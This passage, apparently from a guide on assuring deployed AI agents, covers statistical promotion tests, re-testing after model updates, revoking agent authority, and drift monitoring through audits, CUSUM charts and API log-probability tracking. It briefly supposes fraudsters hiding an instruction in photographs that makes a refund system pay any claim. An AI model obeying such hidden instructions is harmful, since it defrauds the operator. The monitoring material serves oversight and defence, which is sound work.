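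The state could make the first stage stricter without adding cases by allowing fewer disagreements. If it allowed none in 250, a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass only about one time in 2,000, but a system with a true rate of 1% would pass only 8% of the time. Only a larger sample would reduce both the chance of passing the worse system and the chance of failing the better one.

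These calculations treat every disagreement alike, but most are presumably minor, so serious errors need their own threshold. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 cases without one, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 5%. If Doctronic's first two phases produced no serious error in 1,250 patients with one renewal each, the true rate could still be 0.24% of renewals.

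### Repeated looks at the data

A threshold works as calculated only if the organisation tests against it once. Suppose a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% fails on its first 250 cases, and the organisation retests it, unchanged, on another 250. The system has a 13% chance of passing each time, so over five attempts it has about a 50% chance of passing at least once. A manager who checks the running score every morning and promotes the system on the first good day is also giving it repeated chances to pass, though less visibly.

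The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases and check the results once. If the retailer wants to check several times, it can divide the allowed risk of a wrong promotion among the checks. With five checks and a total risk of 5%, the risk for each check is 1%, so the retailer has to use a 99% bound each time. Four disagreements in 250 cases would then show only that the true rate is below about 4.6%.

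A sequential test allows a look after every case. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible error rates. Suppose the retailer would happily promote a system with a 1% error rate, and wants to reject one with 3%. It adds to a running score after each case:

- After a correct decision, ln(0.99/0.97), which is about +0.020.
- After a wrong one, ln(0.01/0.03), which is about −1.099.

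To limit the risk of wrongly promoting or wrongly rejecting a system to 5% each, the sequential test promotes the system when its score reaches +2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. A system that makes no errors passes after 145 cases, and each error means it needs about 54 more correct decisions to pass. A system that makes three errors in the first 20 cases fails. A system with a true error rate of 1% needs roughly 300 cases on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of cases and the same risks needs about 520.

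This method does produce a saving, but it only works if the retailer learns promptly whether each decision was right. Physicians' reviews meet this condition better than disputed payments, which may take weeks to appear. The retailer also has to restart the score whenever it changes the system. Otherwise it could rewrite the instructions after every error and credit the new version with the old version's successes.

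### Errors that occur together

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that errors are independent, which doesn't hold for repeat customers. Fierce Healthcare reports that many Doctronic patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the system has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three prescriptions wrong.

Suppose 250 requests come from 100 patients, an average of 2.5 each, and the correlation between errors for the same patient is 0.4. The design effect is 1 + (2.5 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.6, so the 250 requests provide about as much information as 156 independent ones. Four disagreements then give an upper bound on the disagreement rate of about 4.5% instead of 3.6%. It therefore matters that Doctronic's agreement counts patients, while the state's summary for Legion counts requests. Counting patients guarantees more variety, but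 the tester still has to decide how to score a patient with one good renewal and one bad one.

A single fault, such as a faulty policy update, can also cause errors that affect many people. If the system has the wrong rule for one drug, the mistake may not appear in 250 cases but then appear in hundreds once the system is widely used. Testing each drug separately would help, but with 190 drugs that would take a lot of work.

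### Harms too rare to test for

For very rare harms, the number of cases needed is impractically large. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this argument about safety-critical software. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once per billion hours of operation. Demonstrating that by testing would take several billion hours without a failure, and one billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

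Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little a clean record proves. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody had strong expectations about it beforehand, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. So if the retailer's system had correctly processed 3,000 changes of bank details, the chance of at least one error in the next 3,000 would be about 50%. Evidence about how engineers built a system, or how similar systems have behaved, can justify somewhat more confidence, but they didn't think it could close a gap of many orders of magnitude.

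Testers who know which situation is dangerous can write test cases for it instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose one renewal request in 10,000 involves a harmful combination of drugs. Collecting 300 real examples would take about three million requests, but testers can write 300 in a week. If the system handles all of them correctly, its error rate on that combination is probably below 1%, so the combination causes fewer than about one error in a million requests. This estimate depends on the invented cases resembling real ones, and the method doesn't test combinations nobody has thought of.

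Sampled review after the promotion is also a slow way to find rare serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 has a serious error and the system handles 1,000 a month, a physician who reviews 5–10% of them will see a serious error about once every 10 to 20 months. Complaints and hospital admissions would probably reveal the problem sooner, so the organisation should collect those for every patient, not only those in the sample.

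One objection is that nobody has shown physicians or clerks make fewer than one serious error in 1,000 either. That is a good argument against demanding proof of perfection, and comparing the system with current practice requires an honest estimate of how often people fail. But a fault in a widely used system affects everyone with the same condition on the same day, not only the patients of one physician with a bad habit. So a person should keep approving each action when a harm is grave, too rare to measure, and impossible to contain by limiting the system.

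## What a change to the model, data or rules does to earlier evidence

Suppose the retailer has since found a way to deal with faked photographs, and the system has passed every gate and now pays damaged-item refunds of up to £50 on its own. Three months later, the supplier releases a new version of the underlying model. The retailer's record of seven errors in 1,000 cases is still accurate, but it describes the old version, so the retailer has to decide how much of it applies to the new one.

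### Valid evidence and applicable evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and still in date. It is applicable if the present system and conditions meet the assumptions behind it. A piece of evidence e can support a decision at time t only if it is both:

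Usable(e, t) = Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the state of the system and its surroundings at that time.

When the retailer switches to a new model, the independent check of the old model is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the new one. If the retailer later goes back to the old model and everything else is as it was, it can rely on the check again the same day. But if it turns out that the finance analyst saw the system's answers before marking the cases, the check is invalid and the retailer has to discard it, whichever model is running.

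In Shajari's scheme, an AI system can lose authority when earlier evidence no longer applies to the new version, even if that version is no worse, because nobody has yet shown that the authority is still justified.

### From a change to a loss of authority

Shajari traces the effect of a change through a chain of dependencies. For the new refund model, it would run like this:

1. The supplier replaces the model.
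2. The record of 1,000 cases assumed the old model, so it no longer applies.
3. The claim "the system gets fewer than 2% of damaged-item refunds wrong" loses its support.
4. The retailer's policy requires that claim for Act alone, so the system goes back to Act with approval.

If a change makes no difference at one step in the chain, the later steps stay the same. For example, if the retailer has already tested the new version, the claim is still supported and the system keeps its authority. That authority can't exceed a limit the organisation has set, however good the evidence is.

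The main example is a share-trading agent that was tested on the assumption that prices would not swing too widely and that there would be enough buyers and sellers. A market crisis breaks both assumptions, even though nobody has changed the agent's model, instructions or tools. In a simulation of such a change, the agent could at first place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market left the conditions covered by the tests, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. It regained its original authority when the market returned to the tested conditions. For the retailer, a product recall might have the same effect, since 3,000 claims about one faulty kettle in a day would be unlike the cases in its tests.

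In a further test with a more tolerant policy, the same loss of evidence left the agent trading live, with a limit of $5,000. The organisation therefore still has to choose how much risk to accept. In another test, Shajari changed only the colour theme of a dashboard, and the agent's authority stayed the same. This is the right result, because an organisation that re-tested after every trivial change would probably soon stop re-testing at all.

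Shajari tested the scheme only on a trading program connected to a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows the listed dependencies, but not that the list is complete. Suppose the retailer's app starts compressing customers' photographs more heavily. If nobody recorded that the evidence on damage claims depends on image quality, the software will leave the system's authority unchanged.

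### Approvals already in the queue

A change can also come after the system is authorised to take an action but before the action takes effect. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number, called an epoch. In one example, an order is approved under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. Before it leaves the queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch moves to 42. Software that treats the approval as final will still place the order. Shajari proposes that the software compare the epochs at the point where the order would take effect, reject the old approval, and require a new one under epoch 42.

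The same could easily happen with refunds. Suppose the payment provider goes down on a Saturday night with 300 refunds waiting, and on Sunday the retailer withdraws the system's authority to pay. If the provider comes back on Monday and nothing checks the queue, the system could still pay out up to £15,000. The retailer can prevent this by attaching the current authority version to each payment and checking that the version is still valid just before the money moves.

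Shajari's test left out the queue and presented an outdated approval directly to the software in front of the simulated broker. The software rejected the approval without calling the broker. With a real payment, authority might change in the short gap between the check and the provider's acceptance. After acceptance, the retailer may be unable to recall the payment.

### When a better model is worse for the task

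Re-testing would matter less if a more accurate version simply made fewer of the same mistakes, but new versions also make new ones. Suppose the refund system gets 94% of requests right before an update and 96% afterwards, while 2% of requests newly fail. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 20 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
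| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 40 errors and adds 20, so half of the new version's errors are ones the old version didn't make.

Whether customers gain depends on where those errors fall. Suppose the 40 fixed errors were all on bundles and other requests that the retailer already sends to clerks, while the 20 new ones are on damaged items, which the system handles alone. Errors in unattended work then double from 20 to 40. The more accurate model does more harm until the retailer changes its escalation rules, though the retailer could eventually benefit by letting the system handle bundles.

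Concern about such updates predates today's language models. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor who uses an AI system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she has no reason to start doubting it there. The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score:

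C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

In the refund example, C is 920/940, or 97.9%.

They also tested the effect on people. Online workers played a game in which an AI labelled 150 boxes as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so workers had to learn which boxes the AI got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers replaced an AI that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Compared with no update, workers did worse when the new AI made errors on boxes that the old one had labelled correctly, and better when it added no new errors.

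A change to the model, data or rules affects the evidence for Act with approval as well as Act alone. If the retailer's clerks catch 80% of seeded errors, that figure was measured on the kinds of mistake the old version made. Clerks who have learned to check bundles carefully may approve a wrong refund for a damaged item without checking it, so the seeded test needs new examples after an update.

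Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising new errors during training, and found that developers could often make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy. Only the supplier can change the training, so the retailer has to find the new errors by testing.

### Regressions in recent language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that five updates to small open models introduced errors on problems the old versions had solved. Each update raised average accuracy across the researchers' tasks by 4 to 20 percentage points. In the part they analysed of one set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those.

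The new failures on multiple-choice questions tended to be ones where the old model had low confidence, but on programming problems its confidence predicted them poorly. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify the failures as they happened, and found none that was best for every task and update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often.

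They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The old model also gets wrong some requests that the new one would have got right, so only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Computing many of these signals also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. The retailer could more simply keep the old version for damaged items and use the new one for bundles, if its tests support that split and the supplier still offers both.

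Some apparent regressions are due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 exam questions ten times each, and counted a change only if it was larger than the normal variation between runs. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 but did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did reliably worse on 12.7%. Both percentages are uncertain, because the paper gives two conflicting counts for Llama, and chance alone could explain Qwen's.

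The pattern by subject is more useful to the retailer. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. An overall score would have hidden both losses. Testing each question once was also unreliable. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the questions on which performance had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a fairly stable comparison.

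All these models are small, and neither study used models that reason at length before answering, so the rates for the latest large models could be quite different. The studies do show that new failures can appear even when the average improves.

### Which evidence to repeat

The smallest useful check after a change is for the retailer to rerun a regression set, a fixed collection of past cases with trusted answers. The set should include ordinary requests, every known failure mode and the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If 2% of ordinary requests newly fail, a random sample of 150 ordinary requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one new failure. The old and new versions should be run on the same cases and compared answer by answer, because overall scores don't show which answers changed.

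Larger changes also need shadow running. The heaviest re-check is to repeat the full promotion, with all five assurances and a gradual start. These examples suggest how the retailer might choose, and each column to the right includes the checks before it:

| Change | None | Regression set | Shadow running | Full promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A release the retailer doesn't install | A supplier's fix for one narrow fault | A new version for small refunds | A new version for changes of bank details |
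| Prompt | A note that the model never receives | New wording for a reply | A new way to judge photographs | Permission for a new kind of action |
| Tool | A tool the system can't reach | A faster order search with the same output | A tool that reads courier records | A tool that can change customers' accounts |
| Data source | Records the system doesn't use | The same order data in a new format | Tracking data from a new courier | A new source for the amount each customer paid |
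| User group | More customers of the same kind | Existing customers using a new form | Small businesses buying the same products | Customers in a new country and language |
| Law | A rule on goods the retailer doesn't sell | A longer returns period | A new ground for refunds that calls for judgement | A new limit on what software may decide alone |

A change calls for new evidence only for the assurances it could undermine. A faster order search affects the system's performance but probably not the clerks, so the retailer doesn't need to repeat its seeded tests. A redesigned approval screen doesn't change the system's answers but may change what clerks notice, so the retailer should repeat the seeded tests but doesn't need to rerun the regression set.

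Changes of law need extra care because they can make the expected answers in the regression set wrong. Suppose a new law extends the returns period from thirty days to sixty. If the retailer doesn't update the expected answers, a system that still refuses a return on day 45 will pass, and one that applies the new law will fail. The retailer has to find the past cases where the new rule gives a different answer, correct their expected answers, and add more cases near the sixty-day limit.

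A change in data can do similar damage without triggering an error message. One courier may record a parcel as "delivered" only when the customer signs for it, while its replacement also uses the word for parcels left with a neighbour. After the switch, the system will refuse some valid claims even though it reads the word correctly. Shadow running can reveal this if someone checks the refusals, but a regression set built from the old courier's records can't.

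Small changes also add up. Suppose the retailer makes ten edits to the system's instructions, and each makes a different 0.5% of requests fail. A random set of 150 cases has only about a 53% chance of containing any failure from a particular edit, and a single failure may look like noise, so several edits could pass unnoticed. After all ten, nearly 5% of requests fail. The retailer should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through a full promotion, not only with the one before it, and periodically repeat the full promotion even if every change has been minor.

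### Pinned versions, notice and forced retirement

The retailer can choose its re-check in advance only if it knows a change is coming. Many suppliers offer a model both under a general name, which points to the latest version, and under the name of a fixed version. Using the fixed version, called version pinning, is worth doing for any system that acts alone. Cacioli cites a well-known example of how a model can change under a general name. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

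Pinning keeps the model the same, but the supplier may still change its safety filters or default settings, and pinning has no effect on the retailer's own data or the law. The contract should therefore specify which changes the supplier must announce and how far in advance, and let the retailer test the new version while the old one still runs. The old version can then keep paying refunds, based on the evidence already gathered for it, while the new one runs in shadow.

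The supplier will eventually stop running a pinned version. Suppose it gives 60 days' notice, and the retailer needs one day for the regression set, two weeks for shadow running and six weeks to collect promotion evidence. That takes 57 days, leaving only three to correct a failure. It's safer to start testing when the new version appears than when the supplier announces the old one's retirement.

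If the old version disappears before the tests are complete, the system should go back to Act with approval. Reviewing 700 damaged-item requests at £3 each costs £2,100 a day, and the retailer needs enough clerks to do the work. A retailer that has dismissed its clerks will be under pressure to approve the new version whatever the tests show. It should plan for this before removing the approval step, perhaps by arranging temporary staff or accepting slower refunds for a few weeks.

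The Federal Reserve expects banks to compare the results of models they buy with real outcomes. Doing the same with an AI system helps reveal a change after it has happened, but doesn't replace being told about the change.

### Regulators' rules on change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek authorization for some changes in advance. Its current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, an earlier version recommended that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one,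 though some other modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

In the European Union, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the AI Act, this is roughly a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought may take on the provider's obligations.

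These rules don't apply yet. They have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June. Companies therefore know less about which changes will count as substantial than about when the rules will apply.

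US banking agencies leave more to the bank. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't list changes that require re-testing, but it ties the timing and depth of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes. It also asks banks to monitor whether changes in products, clients, data or markets have affected performance.

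SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, but the agencies still expect a bank to determine suitable controls for such systems through its own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of these systems. For now, a bank with an AI agent has general principles but no specific supervisory standard for changes to it.

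These rules probably don't govern a refund agent, but the retailer can borrow from them. The FDA's approach seems the most useful because it sets the test before anyone knows the result, as the promotion rule does. The retailer's plan might allow a new release of the same model if it gets at least 490 of 500 regression cases right, fails no more than five that the old version got right, and makes no error on bank details. Such a plan covers only changes somebody foresaw. If the new release can also browse the web, the plan shouldn't apply, even if the release gets all 500 cases right.

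### The cost and delay of re-testing

Repeating the full promotion after every change would give the strongest evidence but lose much of the benefit of automation. If the system has to work under approval for six weeks after each new version, the extra reviews cost about £88,000. With a new version every two months, the system would spend about 70% of its time under approval. The retailer might then put off updates for as long as it could and miss improvements.

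Pinning makes thorough testing much easier, because the old version can keep working while the new one is tested. Clerks can also focus on the requests where the two versions disagree. In the example with 94% and 96% accuracy, one version is right and the other wrong on 60 requests in 1,000. Two weeks of shadow running would produce at least 840 such disagreements, which would take at least 70 hours to check at five minutes each. The retailer should also check a sample of the requests where the versions agree.

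An urgent safety fix is a harder case, because keeping the old version is also dangerous. Suppose fraudsters discover that an instruction hidden in a photograph makes the system pay any claim, and they use it 40 times a day at £50 a claim. Waiting six weeks for a full promotion would cost £84,000. If the supplier's fix makes 2% of the 700 daily damaged-item refunds go wrong, at £35 each, those errors would cost £490 a day, compared with the £2,000 a day lost to fraud. On those figures, the retailer should install the fix at once.

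But the retailer won't know whether the figure is 2% until it tests the fix. If the true figure were 10%, the new errors would cost £2,450 a day, more than the fraud. The retailer can avoid this risk by sending the 280 daily claims with photographs to clerks, who won't follow an instruction hidden in a picture. This costs £840 a day and gives it time to run the regression set overnight.

The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a similar compromise when a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. It suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and then restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For the retailer, this could mean installing the fix the next morning with a £20 limit, checking every completed refund for two weeks, and then restoring the £50 limit if the results match the old version's.

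In Shajari's model, a change has to meet the conditions for promotion only if it lets the agent do something it couldn't do before. A lower refund limit or a block on suspicious photographs takes authority away, so the retailer can apply it within minutes and test it afterwards. The retailer should send blocked claims to clerks rather than refuse them, because a filter written in haste will also block some valid claims for cracked kettles.

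## Detecting drift while the system runs

Even if a retailer re-tests the system after every known change, the system's results can get worse between changes. The retailer then has to notice the decline during everyday work, when clerks no longer check each refund.

### Four kinds of drift

The cases can drift, and so can the right answers to them, the system's behaviour, and the standards of the people who check it.

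| What drifts | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Claims for electric scooters grow from 1% to 10% of requests | A change in the mix of products, languages or message lengths |
| Right answers | "My parcel never came" used to be true almost every time, but a fraud ring now sends the same message | Auditors who check with the courier find more wrong payments, though the messages look the same |
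| The system's behaviour | The system starts refusing slightly blurred photographs that it used to accept | Different answers when the retailer reruns a fixed set of cases |
| Reviewers' standards | After months of clean audits, clerks stop looking up the price the customer paid | Different marks when old cases go back into the audit unlabelled |

A system's behaviour may change because the supplier altered the model without notice. Strictly, this is a model change, not drift, but the customer has to detect it the same way.

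Drift in the reviewers' standards can hide the other three kinds. Suppose the true error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, while the share of errors that auditors catch falls from 90% to 45%. The recorded error rate would stay at 1.8%. A strict new auditor could also make an unchanged system look worse. If the retailer slips five previously marked cases into each week's audit, it will have about 65 repeat marks after three months, enough to reveal a large change in standards.

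### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

Input drift is the easiest kind to measure, because software can count products and languages without knowing the right answers. But it is weak evidence of harm. Suppose a sale on kettles doubles the number of damaged-item claims from 700 to 1,400 a day. The system is more accurate on these claims than on its other work, so its overall error rate, excluding the bundles that go to clerks, falls from 0.82% to 0.71%. An alarm on the product mix would go off anyway. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for such false positives and proposes a method designed not to raise an alarm when a shift doesn't reduce performance.

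The fraud ring is the opposite case, because its messages look like honest ones. If false claims rise from 1% to 4% of lost-parcel requests, a monitor that checks only the inputs can't detect the change, and the system pays the false claims with the same confidence as the true ones.

Input monitoring is still useful as an early warning, but the retailer may not know which feature of the messages to watch. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a betting game. Before each new message, the software bets on a feature predicted to have become more common, such as a mention of batteries. The bet wins or loses depending on how the message compares with a calibration set of messages from before any change. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are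 evidence of a shift and trigger the alarm. The software can switch features after every message.

In experiments, as few as 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms, though the theoretical guarantee is only approximate for a small calibration set. On three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe (software that writes up medical consultations), the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. An alarm doesn't establish that the system's answers got worse, so somebody still has to check them.

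### Audit sampling after promotion

While clerks approve each refund, their corrections give the retailer labels, which are records of the right answers. Once the system issues refunds without approval, the retailer stops getting these labels. Suppose the system also pays compensation for late deliveries on its own. It handles 500 cases a week and gets ten (2%) wrong. Six of the ten are overpayments, which customers rarely report. The other four are wrong refusals, and perhaps two of those customers complain, so the retailer records two errors. If overpayments rose from six to 21 a week, the error rate would reach 5%, but the retailer would still record two errors.

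The retailer needs to audit a sample of cases for as long as the system acts alone, so that it still has some labels. A 10% sample is 50 cases a week, or about four hours' work. Software should pick the cases at random after the system has decided them, and auditors should mark them without seeing its decisions. Complaints and cases flagged by a judge model are also worth investigating, but the retailer should count them separately because they aren't a random sample.

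If the retailer stops auditing, its recorded error rate will fall no matter how well or badly the system performs. The retailer will be most tempted to cut the audit after a run of clean results.

### Late outcomes and changed data

Even an auditor can't always label a case right away. A courier may take six weeks to confirm that a parcel was lost. If the error rate on such cases rises from 2% to 5%, the retailer gets no evidence of it for six weeks. At 500 cases a week, the system makes 90 extra errors in that time. Recent cases also look better than they are, because their disputes haven't arrived yet. The retailer should compare cases at the same age. For example, it can compare the share of March refunds that customers' banks disputed within 30 days with the same share for April.

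A system that acts also changes the data people use to judge it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that a successful model should affect the world, so some shift is a sign that it is working. For example, if the system often asks for photographs, customers will start to attach them to their first message. That shift is harmless, but fraudsters also learn which requests the system pays and will send more like them.

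The retailer's archive can change as well. If the retailer adds the system's decisions to it as settled cases, later tests will count the system's old mistakes as correct answers, and its score will rise even if its decisions haven't improved. The retailer should therefore record whether a person or the system decided each case, and test the system only against cases that a person has checked. It can also get labels from the random 5% of requests it holds back for approval, since the system doesn't settle those by itself.

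### A CUSUM chart for audited cases

With 50 audited cases a week and an error rate of 2%, the average week contains one error, but about one week in thirteen contains three or more. A single bad week is therefore weak evidence of drift. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence across weeks.

To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, the retailer gives each audited case a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 5% than at 2%:

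- A wrong decision scores ln(0.05/0.02) = +0.9163.
- A correct decision scores ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.03109.

The chart starts at zero, and after each case

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score)

The retailer raises an alarm when S reaches 3. The method resembles Wald's sequential test for promotion, except that S can't fall below zero. Without that floor, a year of good results would make S strongly negative, and later errors would have to cancel that total before they could trigger an alarm. Starting from zero, S reaches 3 after four errors within 25 audited cases, five within 55 or six within 86.

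Wald's approximations give the average time to an alarm. At an error rate of 5%, the score rises by an average of D₁ = 0.05 × 0.9163 − 0.95 × 0.03109 = 0.01628 per case. At 2%, it falls by an average of D₀ = 0.98 × 0.03109 − 0.02 × 0.9163 = 0.01214. With a threshold of h = 3:

Cases to detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1)/D₁ = 2.05/0.01628 ≈ 126

Cases to a false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/D₀ = 16.09/0.01214 ≈ 1,325

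At 50 audited cases a week, detection takes about two and a half weeks. The system handles about 1,260 cases in that time, and an extra 3% of them, about 38, are errors. A false alarm occurs about once every 26 weeks.

These approximations are rough because they assume that the total lands exactly on 3. Each error adds almost a full point, so the total usually overshoots. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) points out the same weakness in Wald's approximation for a similar chart. Allowing for the overshoot gives roughly 145 cases to detection and 1,900 to a false alarm. Reynolds and Stoumbos published exact methods for charts of this kind in 1999, and a retailer can also simulate its own chart.

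Detection times also vary widely around these averages. Crowder (2023) prefers medians for this reason in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*. In one of his examples, where the share of defective parts rises from 1% to 6%, half of the alarms come within about 30 parts, but one in twenty takes more than about 100. He also applied a CUSUM chart to past tests of an expensive electronic part. It would have raised an alarm near part 1,800, when four parts failed within 61, although the overall failure rate was only 0.2%, below the 0.5% target.

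### Choosing the threshold and the audit rate

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. By the same approximations, with 500 cases a week and a 10% audit:

| Threshold | Weeks to detection | Extra errors by then | Weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 38 | 26 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 56 | 82 |

If an error costs £35, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 adds about £630 to the cost of each real decline, but saves the retailer more than one false investigation a year. Either threshold seems reasonable for late-delivery payments, but not for changes of bank details, where the retailer can't wait for several errors.

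The CUSUM chart detects drift faster than a simple weekly limit. If the retailer instead raised an alarm whenever a week's 50 audited cases included at least four errors, it would get a false alarm about every 56 weeks and take about 4.2 weeks to detect the rise in the error rate to 5%. A CUSUM chart with a similar false-alarm rate takes about 3.3 weeks. Reynolds and Stoumbos likewise found that scoring each item detects changes substantially faster than grouping items into samples.

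The number of extra errors made before drift is detected depends on the share of cases audited, and hardly at all on how busy the system is. A busier system reaches the required number of audited cases sooner, but it also makes errors faster. If detection takes 126 audited cases and drift causes extra errors in 3% of cases, the expected number of extra errors is 126 × 3% divided by the audit rate, which gives about 38 at a 10% audit rate and 189 at 2%.

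A chart designed to detect a jump to 5% is slow to detect a smaller rise. If the error rate rises only to 3%, the alarm takes roughly 500 audited cases, or ten weeks. The retailer could add a second chart for small rises, and others for each kind of request, but every chart adds false alarms. Ten independent charts with a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm every two or three weeks, and staff would probably start to ignore them. The retailer would do better to keep a few charts for errors that matter and raise their thresholds.

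### Guarantees with fewer human labels

A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the user chooses. The method supplements a small number of human labels with a second model's labels for many more cases.

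The method corrects for the second model's mistakes, which would otherwise distort the result. Suppose the judge model marks 1% of the unaudited refunds as wrong. On the audited refunds, it marks 1.5% as wrong while people find 4%. The judge misses 2.5 percentage points of errors, so the corrected estimate for all refunds is 1% + 2.5% = 3.5%. The software then calculates a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a tolerance. A poor judge slows detection but doesn't break the guarantee, which is useful because judge models often share the system's errors.

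The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered questions. At each step, they had one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the human labels. Using a stronger labelling model reduced the average time to an alarm from 509 steps with a small Qwen model to 450 with GPT-4.1. In most of the experiments, the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for a retailer that has to stop payments at each one.

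The extra labels therefore shortened a delay of 250 steps by only about 30. The method also tracks the average error rate since launch, which is a bigger drawback for the retailer. Suppose the system runs for 50 weeks at a 2% error rate and then jumps to 5%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The average would take another 25 weeks to reach 3%. The retailer could restart the average every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The CUSUM chart is better for detecting a sudden decline after a long good record.

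### Undeclared changes in hosted models

Most retailers will use a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so they can't inspect it for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to monitor such models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x" as a prompt, asked for one token, and recorded the logarithms.

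The readings vary a little even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests share the same hardware. The researchers therefore compared the averages of adjacent sets of 24 hourly readings. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because anyone can download their files. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

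No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Some of the 37 may have been hardware or software changes with no practical effect on answers. The method can't identify the cause of a change or determine whether the new version is better or worse at refunds. The retailer can use a detected change as a trigger to rerun its regression set, as it would after an announced update.

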